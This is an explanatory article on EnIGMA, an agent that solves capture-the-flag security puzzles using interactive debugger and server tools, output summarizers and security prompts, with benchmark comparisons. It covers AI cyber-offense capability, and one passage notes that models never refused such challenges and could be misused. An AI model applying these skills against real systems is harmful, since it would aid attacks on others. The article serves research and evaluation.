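# The design of EnIGMA, a language model agent for security puzzles

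## What is EnIGMA, and why did a coding agent need new tools for security puzzles?

EnIGMA is a language model agent that solves capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are puzzles that students and professionals use to practise computer security. A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a computer, reads the result and chooses the next command. EnIGMA extends SWE-agent, a 2024 agent from Princeton University that fixes software bugs. It keeps SWE-agent's commands for reading and editing files and adds a debugger and a server connection that the model can operate step by step, a component that shortens long outputs, and prompts for security work.

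The open-source SWE-agent project (2024) released EnIGMA, short for Enhanced Interactive Generative Model Agent, on 24 September 2024 as version 0.7.0 of its coding agent software. EnIGMA's first author, Talor Abramovich, began a master's degree at Tel Aviv University in January 2024 after working as a cybersecurity researcher in Israeli intelligence. According to Abramovich's web page, Ofir Press of Princeton advised the work through a university course on natural language processing.

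The other fifteen authors came from two existing teams. Five of them, four at Princeton and John Yang at Stanford, had built SWE-agent. The remaining ten, at New York University (NYU) and its Abu Dhabi campus, had assembled a public set of 200 challenges for testing language models, described in *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024). The joint team presented EnIGMA at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver (NYU Tandon, 2025). By then the paper had a new title, *Interactive Tools Substantially Assist LM Agents in Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, which emphasizes the tools and omits the agent's name.

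### Capture-the-flag challenges

CTF contests go back to the hacker convention DEF CON in 1993. In the "attack-defense" form, teams protect their own systems while attacking those of others. EnIGMA works on the other form, "Jeopardy", in which each challenge hides a string of characters, called the flag, that the solver must find. The solver gets a short description, usually some files, and sometimes the address of a server that runs part of the puzzle. One easy challenge in NYU's set provides a file of seemingly random numbers and the remark that its sender swears it is a QR code. Another provides a program that should print the flag but doesn't.

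Shao and colleagues took their 200 challenges from NYU's annual student competition and sorted them into the six usual categories:

| Category | Challenges | What the solver has to do | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 | Recover a message from its encrypted form | Mathematics software, a server connection |
| Reverse engineering | 51 | Work out what a program does without its source code | Decompilers, which turn machine code back into readable code |
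| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | 39 | Use a flaw in a compiled program to gain access | Debuggers, a server connection |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | Varied, for example examining an Android app | Depends on the task |
| Web | 19 | Find a weakness in a website | Command-line web clients |
| Forensics | 15 | Recover hidden data from damaged files or network recordings | File and image analysis |

Such puzzles are good tests for agents because they take many steps and a computer can grade them by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag. EnIGMA co-author Meet Udeshi, an NYU doctoral student, told NYU Tandon that CTFs are very good simulations but "not true cybersecurity problems that you would face in the real world".

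### A model as a new kind of user

EnIGMA builds on the view that a language model agent needs an interface designed for it. Human programmers rarely work in a bare Linux shell, the text prompt at which a user types commands. They use editors that number lines and flag errors. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models are a new category of end user and need comparable help, adapted to how they work. A person can skim a long printout, but a model has to process every line. Each line costs money and takes up room in the limited text the model can handle at once, and irrelevant text can make its performance worse. Yang and colleagues therefore built an agent-computer interface (ACI), which determines the commands a model may use and the form in which it receives the computer's replies. They left the model unchanged and designed the interface partly by reading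 through the agent's runs to see where it got stuck.

That work produced four design principles. Actions should be simple. Many shell commands have dozens of options, while SWE-agent's `goto` takes only a line number. Actions should also be compact, so that a single command completes a useful step. In a plain shell, changing several lines of a file means rewriting the whole file or chaining substitutions that print nothing when they succeed. SWE-agent's `edit` command replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the result.

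Feedback to the model should be informative but concise. SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time, with a count of the lines above and below. If a search has more than 50 hits, SWE-agent shows none of them and suggests narrowing the query. Finally, guardrails should stop mistakes from spreading. A syntax checker runs after every edit to a Python file. If the edit has introduced an error, SWE-agent restores the old text and shows the model the error, the edit as it would have looked, and the original. However, because the checker rejects half-finished changes, a model deleting an argument from a function must first delete every use of it or do everything in one edit.

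Yang and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time and running the agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18.0% of the tasks using the full interface, 10.3% without the `edit` command, and 15.0% without the syntax check. It solved 14.3% when the file viewer showed 30 lines at a time and 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files.

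The search tools give the best support for treating a model as a different kind of user. Yang and colleagues also tried a search that steps through matches one by one, as text editors built for people do. The agent solved 12.0% of tasks with it, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool, because the model tended to call up every match in turn and could use up its budget that way. Some of these differences are small, since three percentage points on 300 tasks is nine tasks. The agent solved 23 fewer tasks without the editor, which is harder to attribute to chance.

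SWE-agent's 18.0% compares with 11.0% for an agent that had the same model but only a Linux shell, so the interface as a whole added seven percentage points. The SWE-agent paper's introduction gives the gain as 10.7 points, which matches a shell-only agent that solved 7.33% without a demonstration (a worked example in its prompt). SWE-agent had a demonstration, so 11.0% is the fairer baseline. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, SWE-agent solved 12.47%, against 3.8% for the best earlier system, which did not interact with a computer.

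These results come from the models of 2024. The SWE-agent team now develops a successor, mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only bash, the standard Linux shell. It solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a different selection of 500 tasks that human annotators have checked. Its developers write that much of the special interface became unnecessary as models improved, and SWE-bench uses this bare agent to compare models. Schmid (2026), in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, reported that stripping a coding agent of every tool except bash and a media viewer left task completion in the same range. So the ACI was originally useful at least partly because models were weaker. But it was designed for finding, reading and changing files, and security puzzles added a different kind of difficulty.

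### Programs that wait for an answer

SWE-agent's loop relies on each command finishing. The model writes a command, the shell runs it, and the output goes back to the model once the command finishes. Listing a folder and running a test both work this way. A decompiler can too, if it takes a program file, prints the reconstructed code and exits.

A debugger runs another program, halts it at a chosen point, prints a prompt and waits for an instruction. The user looks at the program's memory to decide where to halt next. A connection to a challenge server is similar, since the server may send a line and then do nothing until it gets a reply. In some cryptography challenges, the solver has to work out each reply from what the server has just sent.

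Programmers call this pattern a read-eval-print loop, and the shell is one example. According to SWE-agent's *Interactive Agent Tools (IATs)*, a page of the project's documentation, agents of the time built their interface around one running shell and could not start a second loop inside or alongside it. In SWE-agent's prompt, Yang and colleagues told the model to issue one command at a time and to avoid interactive programs such as the text editor vim or Python's own prompt, which the environment did not support. They advised it to write a script and run that instead. They attributed the lack of support to Docker containers, the sealed-off environments in which the agent runs its commands.

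This is good advice for fixing bugs, because a script that reproduces the bug runs to its end and shows whether the bug is still there. It works less well when the solver does not yet know what to look for. With scripts alone, a model studying an unfamiliar program has to write all its debugger instructions in advance, run them, read the output and restart the program for the next question. A model scripting an exchange with a server has to anticipate the server's replies. This makes the work harder, but not impossible. The earlier NYU agent already had debuggers in its container, along with pwntools, a Python library for scripting exchanges with programs and servers. It used them through a general tool for running commands.

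It is difficult to tell from that agent's record how much the missing tools hurt its performance. Shao and colleagues counted its failures by type and found that with GPT-4, 7.4% were failures to connect to the challenge, while in 38.3% the model gave up and in 24.9% it ran out of rounds. Connection failures made up 10.7% of the failures with GPT-3.5 and 4.3% with Claude 3. These counts do not isolate the effect of the missing tools, because a connection can fail for reasons that a better tool would not fix, and a model may well give up because it cannot make progress with a debugger.

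*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), a paper on a later agent called CTFAgent, reports that models also had numerous difficulties with static command-line tools when CTFAgent's developers replicated earlier work. The developers added interactive commands, as well as hints that appear when the model calls a tool it tends to misuse. They noticed that the agent would read a program's disassembly, a listing of its machine instructions, and start writing a solution without looking at the much more readable decompiled code. Interactive commands don't fix that habit, so some of the trouble came from how the model chose its tools.

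NYU Tandon's announcement instead attributes the gap to security tools having graphical interfaces, while language models process text. That is true of some security tools, but EnIGMA's debugger is built on gdb and its server connection replaces netcat, and both gdb and netcat are text programs. The documentation explains these two better. They wait for input, and the agent had no way to keep them waiting while it did something else.

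EnIGMA's design follows how security experts work. They keep several programs open and move between them, and EnIGMA can likewise hold a debugger or a server connection open while the main shell stays available. Much of the rest resembles SWE-agent. The run log in SWE-agent's *EnIGMA Tutorial* lists the same file viewer, search commands and syntax-checking editor, but the `submit` command hands in a flag instead of a code patch.

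### Dual use

The team acknowledged to NYU Tandon that EnIGMA could help security professionals find and patch vulnerabilities more efficiently, but could also serve malicious ends. Both uses depend on how far skill at puzzles carries over to real systems. Udeshi cautioned that CTFs are simulations but expected much of that skill to carry over, saying that an agent that can solve these challenges has "substantial cybersecurity skills" and could try hundreds of approaches by itself when assessing a real system.

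In the NYU group's earlier experiments, Shao and colleagues saw no model refuse a challenge on ethical grounds. They took this as a sign that models understand the educational setting of CTFs, but granted that people could misuse the same readiness. Their reading is generous, because the prompt introduced the model as a top CTF player and described the task as a CTF challenge. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models recognised a harmless exercise or accepted whatever label they were given.

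The EnIGMA team told representatives of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI about its results. The agent is publicly available as a mode of the SWE-agent software, which anyone may use and modify under the MIT licence.

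## How does the agent use a debugger or a server while keeping its shell?

EnIGMA runs the debugger or the server connection as a separate process and gives the model shell commands that relay instructions to that process. The shell only passes the instructions along, so it is soon free for other work, while the debugger keeps its place in the program. The EnIGMA team calls such a set of commands an interactive agent tool (IAT).

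### The ten commands

The debugging tool has six commands and the connection tool has four. The configuration in SWE-agent's tutorial shows what each of them passes on. (A breakpoint is a place in a program where the debugger halts it.)

| Command | Purpose | Instructions it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| `debug_start` | Load a program and halt it at its first instruction | `set confirm off`, `file`, `set args` (if there are arguments), `starti` |
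| `debug_add_breakpoint` | Choose a place to halt, by function name, address or source line | `break` |
| `debug_continue` | Let the program run on | `continue` |
| `debug_step` | Run one machine instruction, or a given number of them | `stepi` |
| `debug_exec` | Use any other feature of gdb | Whatever the model writes |
| `debug_stop` | End the debugging session | `quit` |
| `connect_start` | Connect to a server's address and port | `connect` |
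| `connect_sendline` | Send the server one line | `sendline` |
| `connect_exec` | Give the connection program any other instruction | Whatever the model writes |
| `connect_stop` | Close the connection | `quit` |

SWE-agent's documentation compares the simple debugger commands to the buttons for frequent operations in graphical debuggers. The commands follow SWE-agent's principles of simple, compact actions, and they can check their input. `debug_start` rejects a file that does not exist or is not executable, and `debug_step` accepts only a positive whole number.

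`debug_start` also uses `set confirm off`, which stops gdb from asking yes-or-no questions. Normally gdb asks for confirmation if the user quits while a program is still running, and an agent that expects gdb to be ready for its next instruction could get stuck at that prompt.

gdb has too many functions for each to have its own command, so `debug_exec` passes any instruction through to it. A model needs `debug_exec` even for ordinary debugging, because none of the other five commands is designed to read a value from the program's memory or from a register, one of the processor's small internal stores. Without it, a model could halt a program in the right place but would have no way to see what the program had computed.

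`connect_exec` seems less important because the configuration shows the connection program receiving only three instructions, `connect`, `sendline` and `quit`, and each already has its own command. `connect_sendline` handles most of the interaction with the server. It accepts both text and bytes written as hexadecimal codes, since a server may require bytes that can't be typed on a keyboard.

The shell code behind `connect_sendline` has a small flaw. It does not put quotation marks around the model's line when passing it on, so the shell can alter the text. The shell reduces repeated spaces to one and replaces a standalone asterisk with a list of the files in the current folder, so a model that answers a server with "2 * 3" could send file names in place of the asterisk.

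### The route of a command

Suppose the model writes `debug_add_breakpoint add_numbers`. The environment, the software that carries text between the model and the container, passes this line to the main shell like any other command. A shell function then prints two lines between markers that contain the word INTERACTIVE, and ends. One line, `SESSION=gdb`, names the session, and the other, `break add_numbers`, is the instruction.

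The environment finds the marked lines in the shell's output, passes the instruction to the gdb process, and returns the reply to the model. The function itself never contacts gdb. The shell stays available because the command finishes as soon as it has printed its text.

SWE-agent's configuration contains the functions that print the marked lines and the settings for the programs that receive the instructions. The handover between them is an inference, supported by the `submit` command, which prints the flag between similar markers. In the tutorial's run log, the environment extracts the flag and ends the run.

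The environment also has to detect when a reply is complete. Because gdb keeps running after it replies, the environment looks for the prompt gdb prints when it is ready for another instruction. The configuration specifies this prompt as "(gdb)" followed by a space.

Server connections need an extra step because Netcat, the usual program for them, prints no prompt, and replies from different servers have no common ending. EnIGMA therefore uses its own connection program, which prints the prompt "(nc)", so the environment can look for the same text whichever server it connects to. It can still be hard to tell when a server has finished sending, because servers sometimes pause partway through a reply.

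According to its documentation, OpenHands, a platform for software agents, instead gives the model one general terminal, where it can start an interactive program directly, for example by typing `python3`. A setting determines how long the tool waits for the terminal to change before it returns the output. This works with programs that nobody has prepared for, but a slow program can look as if it has finished, and the tool may still wait the full time for a fast one. EnIGMA avoids this guesswork with gdb by looking for the debugger's prompt, "(gdb)", but it needs a separate set of commands and settings for every new program. It could also misjudge when the output has ended if the program under study printed "(gdb)".

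After `debug_continue`, the prompt may not come back, because the program is looping forever or waiting for input that the model hasn't given it. To handle this, the configuration sets `signal_for_interrupt_limit` to 3 and `timeout_duration_on_interrupt` to 5 seconds for both tools. Judging by these names, the environment sends up to three interrupt signals, the equivalent of pressing Ctrl-C, and allows five seconds for a response. In gdb an interrupt normally halts the program and brings back the prompt, so the model can keep its session even if the program stalls. The five-second limit applies only after an interrupt and doesn't restrict how long an ordinary command may run.

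### The status line and the blocklist

EnIGMA's model receives only text and has no screen showing which programs are open, so the environment ends every observation (the text it returns after a command) with a status line showing the open file, the current directory and the interactive session. Empty fields read "n/a". If a command prints nothing, the environment returns a sentence confirming that the command ran successfully, followed by the status line.

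The session field comes from a single variable in the main shell. `debug_start` sets it to "gdb" plus the program's name and arguments, `connect_start` sets it to "connect" plus the server's address and port, and the two stop commands clear it. The field therefore reflects the last start or stop command, not whether the debugger is still running.

That makes it unclear whether a model can have a debugger and a server connection open at the same time. A person might well want both, to study a local copy of a program while connected to the server that runs it. Every instruction names its session, so the messages could serve two programs at once, but the status line could show only one. If the model connected to a server while debugging, the connection would replace the debugger in the status line, and a later `debug_stop` would change the field to "n/a" even though the connection was still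 open.

Neither the configuration nor SWE-agent's documentation has a rule about opening a second session, so what happens depends on the environment's code. Closing one session before opening the next is safer.

The arrangement also depends on the model not starting interactive programs directly. If it typed plain `gdb`, the debugger would take over the main shell. EnIGMA therefore uses a blocklist to block `gdb` and the text editors vim, vi, emacs and nano. A model that tries one of them receives a message that the environment does not support the operation and that it should consider the interactive commands it has. The message is the same for every program, so it doesn't mention `debug_start` when the model tries `gdb`. It is also slightly misleading when the model tries `vim`, because the replacement is SWE-agent's ordinary `edit` command rather than one of the interactive commands.

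A second list contains `python`, `bash` and other commands that open a prompt when typed alone. EnIGMA's instructions tell the model to run scripts with `python` followed by a file name, so this list presumably blocks only the bare command. Similarly, the configuration appears to allow the reverse-engineering program radare2 only with the `-c` option, which supplies its commands in advance. Netcat is on neither list, but the model's prompt includes an instruction to limit netcat's running time, for example to five seconds.

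### A short session

The toy program `add` shows how the parts fit together. It takes two numbers and passes them to the function `add_numbers`. The program and its source code, `add.c`, are in the folder `/toy`, and the directory field of the status line shows `/toy` throughout.

| The model's command | Result | Status: open file | Status: interactive session |
|---|---|---|---|
| `debug_start ./add 2 3` | gdb loads the program and halts it at its first instruction | n/a | gdb ./add 2 3 |
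| `debug_add_breakpoint add_numbers` | gdb confirms breakpoint 1 | n/a | gdb ./add 2 3 |
| `debug_continue` | The program runs and halts in `add_numbers` | n/a | gdb ./add 2 3 |
| `debug_exec 'info registers rdi'` | gdb shows that the register `rdi` holds 2 | n/a | gdb ./add 2 3 |
| `open add.c` | The file viewer in the main shell prints the source code | /toy/add.c | gdb ./add 2 3 |
| `debug_stop` | gdb quits | /toy/add.c | n/a |

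On an ordinary 64-bit Linux PC, `rdi` holds the first whole number that a program passes to a function, so the 2 is the first of the two numbers. The model could not have run the fifth command if the debugger had been running inside the main shell. That command reads a file while the program stays paused in the middle of `add_numbers`, and the model could then read another register without starting again.

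### Commands that run once

EnIGMA has two more commands for studying compiled programs, `decompile` and `disassemble`. Both run Ghidra, an open-source reverse-engineering program, without its graphical interface. They return text and exit, so neither needs a session.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes these two as static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and the debugger commands as dynamic analysis. In the toy example, decompiling `add` would show that it adds two numbers, while the debugger shows which numbers it received on a particular run.

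To keep the output short, both commands return one function at a time. The default is `main`, where a program's own code usually begins. If there is no `main`, the command tries other common names for the starting point. If none match, it lists the functions the program contains so the model can try one of those. A single function can still run to many lines, which EnIGMA's summarizers handle.

Ghidra analyses the whole program on the first call and saves the results, so later calls only have to look up a function. But the code in SWE-agent's tutorial identifies the saved results only by the program's name. If a model alters a program and decompiles it again under the same name, it gets the old decompiled code. The tutorial's code also drops the folder from the path before calling Ghidra, so the first call fails unless the shell is in the program's folder. A model could easily mistake the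 old code or the failed call for a fact about the program.

### Does access to a debugger help?

There is also no guarantee that a model will use the special commands regularly, as Zhuo and colleagues caution. They copied EnIGMA's interface to collect training examples from other models. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models use a debugger in ordinary programming.

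Debug-gym is a text environment in which an agent repairs Python code using tools that include pdb, Python's built-in debugger. Yuan and colleagues compared three simple agents. The first could view files, rewrite code and run the tests. The second also had pdb, and the third received pdb only after its fifth rewrite attempt. Each agent had at most 50 steps and ten rewrites per task, and the team averaged the results over three runs of each experiment.

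The debugger made no clear difference on 133 short programming exercises. With GPT-4o, adding it lowered the success rate from 76.4% to 69.7%. Most of these exercises require a single function with simple logic, so a debugger can reveal little.

The team also wrote ten small buggy programs of the kind a person would use a debugger to fix. On these, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rose from 83.3% to 100% when pdb was available from the start, while that of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 56.7% to 36.7%. With only ten programs, solving or missing one in all three runs changes the score by ten points.

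The largest gains came on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench:

| Model | Tasks solved without pdb | With pdb from the start | With pdb after five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit from the debugger and that early access to it can harm weaker ones. The results fit the first claim better than the second, since GPT-4o's loss of 1.9 points is within the variation between runs and Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly. These scores aren't directly comparable with SWE-agent's 18.0%, because debug-gym let its agents read the tests used to grade their repairs.

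It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the debugger itself. Without pdb, o1-preview and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, although both easily beat it on the other two sets of tasks, so something about the basic agent probably held them back. Yuan and colleagues found that in this agent every model except Claude tended to go straight to rewriting, and an agent that wastes ten rewrites fails the task. Pdb gave the models something to do without using up a rewrite, and the prompt for the agents with pdb included an instruction to gather information before proposing a repair. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from looking before editing. Testing an agent with the same advice but no debugger would have helped separate the two effects.

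In one run on the small buggy programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed signs of skill with the debugger. It set a breakpoint, let the program run to it, printed several variables, removed the breakpoint and fixed the bug with one rewrite. But the team judged that the agents were more often far from using such tools meaningfully. It suspected that on the short exercises the agents issued pdb commands without a clear strategy. It blamed the agents' minimal design and a shortage of step-by-step debugging records in the models' training data.

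The debug-gym results are evidence about access to a debugger, but not about the design of EnIGMA's debugger commands, because debug-gym's pdb tool passes every instruction straight through, much as `debug_exec` does, and has no dedicated commands for actions such as setting a breakpoint. The tasks also differ. An agent repairing Python can read the source code and the error messages from failed tests, so it can often find a bug without a debugger. In a reverse-engineering challenge, the agent doesn't have the source code, which makes a debugger more valuable but also requires the model to understand registers and machine instructions.

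## How does EnIGMA handle long outputs, and what do its prompts and demonstrations add?

When a command prints more than a set number of lines, EnIGMA either saves the output to a file for the model to open or has a language model summarize it. Its prompts also steer the model away from commands that print too much. A demonstration can show the model how to use the special tools, but the sample run in SWE-agent's tutorial doesn't include a demonstration.

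### Why long outputs hurt

Each time an agent needs a new command, it sends the model the whole run so far. In SWE-agent's sample run, GPT-4 takes three steps to solve a trivial challenge whose description contains the flag. The last call contained 3,198 tokens (the fragments of words that models read). The three calls totaled 8,581 because each one repeated the opening instructions. The agent likewise resends a long early output at every later step, which costs money each time.

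In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) estimate that command output makes up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of the coding agent SWE-agent, based on a preliminary test with 50 bug-fixing tasks. According to JetBrains Research (2025), several studies confirm that models often use information poorly as the text grows. Some outputs also exceed a model's token limit. Yang and colleagues (2024) found the 8,000-token limit of Meta's Llama 3 too small for SWE-agent.

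To shorten the history, SWE-agent kept only the last five observations in full and collapsed each older one into a single line. On the 300 SWE-bench tasks, its score fell from 18.0% to 15.0% when it kept the full history. In a smaller trial on 37 development tasks, the shorter history did better in seven of eight comparisons across two models, usually by a point or two. Both results are for 2024 models and may not hold for newer ones.

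EnIGMA's summarizers act on each output as it arrives, because a single huge output may overflow the model's context limit immediately. Collapsing old observations wouldn't prevent this, since it leaves each output in full for five turns. The history setting is blank in the tutorial's log, so the log doesn't show whether EnIGMA also collapses older observations.

### The two summarizers

SWE-agent's *Summarizers Configuration* describes both components. The simple summarizer saves the full text of a long output to a file, then sends the model a warning with instructions to view the file using SWE-agent's `open` command. It doesn't use a second model.

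The language model summarizer makes an extra call to a model, by default the same one that runs the agent. It sends the model the long output, the agent's last command and some context about the challenge. The model writes a short summary of what is relevant to the challenge, and the agent receives this with a warning that the original output exceeded the line limit. Users can rewrite the summarizer's prompt, choose a different model and cap its spending.

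The sample run sets the limit at 105 lines, just above the file viewer's output for a full window, which is 100 lines of the file plus up to three lines of header and counts. With a much lower limit, opening a saved file could itself produce an output long enough to save. The log doesn't include the summarizer's name, but it lists no prompts for a language model summarizer, which suggests that the run used the simple one.

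### Reading a 2,000-line disassembly

If a model runs `disassemble` on a large function and gets a 2,000-line listing, the output takes up 30,000 tokens, assuming 15 tokens per line. That is over ten times the length of the sample run's opening prompt and nearly a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token limit.

With the simple summarizer, the model opens the saved file and sees lines 1 to 100. Each scroll moves the window by 98 lines, leaving an overlap of two, so reading the whole listing takes 20 scrolls. From the third scroll in a row, the viewer displays a warning that repeated scrolling is very inefficient, with a recommendation to use `search_file` instead.

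The warning is justified. If the agent keeps every window in its history, the model processes one window after the first step, two after the next and 21 after the last. Reading a 2,000-line file this way means processing 231 windows, or 23,100 lines. The simple summarizer saves much of this processing only if the model searches the file instead of paging through it. The model could search for `cmp`, the instruction that compares two values, and jump to the comparisons that look important. EnIGMA's configuration sets the `search_file` limit at 100 matching lines.

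The language model summarizer reads the 2,000 lines once, in an extra call. It might then give the agent a few sentences explaining that the function scrambles the user's input and compares the result with a stored table. The agent can continue at the next step without scrolling 20 times or adding the listing to its history.

However, the summary may leave out the table's contents, which a solver needs exactly. One wrong byte in a key or an address can ruin a solution, and the agent can't tell from the summary whether the summarizer copied a number correctly. The summarizer also has to decide what is relevant before the agent has worked out how to solve the challenge. SWE-agent's documentation mentions a saved copy only for the simple summarizer, so an agent that needs a missing detail may have to rerun the command and save the output to a file.

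### Later evidence on summaries

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a modified agent called EnIGMA+ to test models on more than 300 CTF challenges. They went back to the simple summarizer because decompiled code could be too long for some models. By default, the language model summarizer has the same length limit as the agent, so an output that is too long for the agent can also be too long for the summarizer.

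EnIGMA's settings also allow another solution, giving the summarizer a different model with a higher limit. But in a comparison of models, this second model would read some of the output for each model being compared. *Cyber-Zero* gives a practical reason for its change and doesn't report a test of whether the change affected the number of challenges solved.

*The Complexity Trap* measured the effect of a different kind of summary. Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per task, and compared three ways of handling the agent's history. The first kept everything. The second replaced every command output older than the last ten turns with a short placeholder, but kept all of the model's reasoning and commands. The third used a language model to condense 21 turns into a summary whenever 31 had built up, leaving the latest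 ten intact.

The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Full history | Old outputs omitted | History summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
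| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both ways of shortening the history roughly halved the cost in most cases. Omitting old outputs was cheapest for four of the five setups, and summaries did not consistently increase the number of tasks solved. The margins of error are three to four points, so most of the differences in solve rate could be due to chance. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, which solved significantly fewer tasks with either method than with its full history, despite the paper's general claim that neither method significantly reduced the solve rate.

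Summaries cost more partly because writing them accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost. They also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with old outputs omitted. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

They then combined the two methods, omitting old outputs from the start and summarizing only after many more turns had built up. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the combination cost 7% less than omission alone and 11% less than summaries alone. A version that reused the original settings made the agent less cost-efficient, so the savings depend on tuning.

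These results apply only loosely to EnIGMA. Lindenbauer and colleagues shortened outputs that the agent had already read and had at least ten turns to act on. EnIGMA's language model summarizer condenses an output that the agent has never seen, so an omission could do more damage. But a single listing may be far longer than anything in a bug-fixing run, and may be too long to leave in full. Still, the study weakens the assumption that a model-written summary must be better than a cruder method. EnIGMA's simple summarizer is less crude than a placeholder because the agent can still open the full text.

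### The prompt

Summarizers handle long outputs after a command has run, while EnIGMA's prompt is meant to prevent some of these outputs. Its instructions direct the model to use `open` instead of `cat`, which prints a whole file, and `search_file` instead of `grep`, which prints every match. They also forbid commands that print raw binary data and suggest programs that display the bytes as readable codes.

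The prompt has two parts. The general part introduces the model as "a skilled cybersecurity professional and top CTF player", gives the format of the flag, lists some of the installed security software and documents every special command. The other part describes the challenge, with its category, name, points and files, followed by eight numbered tips. In the sample run, the two parts totaled 2,629 tokens.

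Several tips concern which tools to use. The model should prefer existing programs to writing a lot of code, and should use the interactive commands supplied to it. It should avoid brute force (trying every possibility), but write a script if brute force is unavoidable. Another tip is that the container has internet access and the model may use any online resource. This is realistic for a CTF player, but it could let a model look up a published solution to an old challenge.

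Each response must contain one discussion, in which the model explains its plan, and one command. The prompt repeats the one-command rule several times, partly in capitals, and instructs the model to wait for the result of each command. If a response breaks the format, the environment sends an error message that restates the format. The rule makes responses easy to process and discourages the model from inventing the environment's replies, a behavior called soliloquizing in the EnIGMA paper.

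Parts of EnIGMA's prompt are confusing. It instructs the model to use the interactive tools but also, in capitals, not to use any interactive commands, before explaining that the supplied ones are allowed. It describes `scroll_up` as moving the window down, and its description of the shell prompt omits the interactive session field that EnIGMA added to the status line. A capable model can probably work around these mistakes, but they show that the prompt was partly adapted from SWE-agent's.

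NYU Tandon lists these specialized prompts among the framework's features. SWE-agent's documentation doesn't include a test of EnIGMA without them, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the tools they describe.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows the model how to use commands that a prompt can describe. According to SWE-agent's *Changing the demonstrations*, each demonstration is a completed run. It comes between the general instructions and the new task, so the model reads a full sequence of thoughts, commands and results before it starts.

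To make a demonstration, a user picks a saved run or creates one by hand, typing each thought and command in place of the model. The user then converts the run to a readable file and edits it. The old outputs may no longer match the edited commands, so SWE-agent can replay the commands and record new outputs. Finally, the user enters the file's location in the agent's configuration, which can list more than one demonstration.

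The documentation doesn't describe any automatic way to choose demonstrations, such as matching them to a challenge's category, and the list of demonstrations in the sample run is empty. The choice of demonstration could matter a good deal, since a cryptography example may never use the debugger and a reverse-engineering example may never connect to a server.

SWE-agent's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a demonstration substantially improves the agent's ability to solve new issues. The effect measured in 2024 was more modest. Removing the demonstration lowered SWE-agent's score from 18.0% to 16.3%, or five tasks. The agent with only a Linux shell gained 11 tasks from its demonstration, possibly because SWE-agent's simple, documented commands need less explanation, as Yang and colleagues intended. But a difference of six tasks is weak evidence for this.

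A demonstration also adds text that the agent has to resend at every step. The shell-only agent's average cost per solved task rose from $0.79 without a demonstration to $1.46 with one. Some of that increase may come from solving harder tasks, which take more steps.

EnIGMA may have more to gain from demonstrations than SWE-agent did. Yang and colleagues note that an example using complicated commands can show the agent how to use them properly and may lead it to use them more often. EnIGMA's debugger commands seem likely to benefit, because a model has to use several of them in the right order before it gets any useful information. A demonstration also puts a debugging record in the prompt, and the debug-gym team thought such records were scarce in training data.

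## How much do the interactive tools help?

EnIGMA solved far more challenges than earlier agents when it came out, but later tests give mixed evidence on whether its interactive tools were the reason. Agents without such tools have beaten it in some comparisons and done worse in others. The choice of language model has often mattered more than the tools.

### The original results

The EnIGMA team tested its agent on 390 challenges from four benchmarks. According to NYU Tandon, the agent solved more than three times as many as previous agents. The 3.3-fold improvement claimed in SWE-agent's release notes applies only to the NYU challenges.

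*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) repeats EnIGMA's score of 72 out of 100 on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level tasks. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao et al., 2025) lists its scores with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 13.5% on NYU CTF Bench, 20.0% on the 40 professional-level tasks of Cybench, and 26.0% on 50 challenges from the training platform HackTheBox. The threefold gain started from a low base. EnIGMA solved 27 of the 200 NYU challenges, which implies a previous best of about eight.

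SWE-agent's documentation states that a baseline agent without the interactive tools "does worse than EnIGMA", but gives no figure. The scores above don't isolate the tools' effect, because EnIGMA also added new prompts, summarizers and file commands, and often used a newer model. To measure what the debugger adds, a tester has to remove only the debugger and rerun the same challenges with the same model. Even that result would depend on the rest of the system. For example, if a model rarely opens the debugger because its prompt doesn't show how to use it, removing the debugger will barely change the score.

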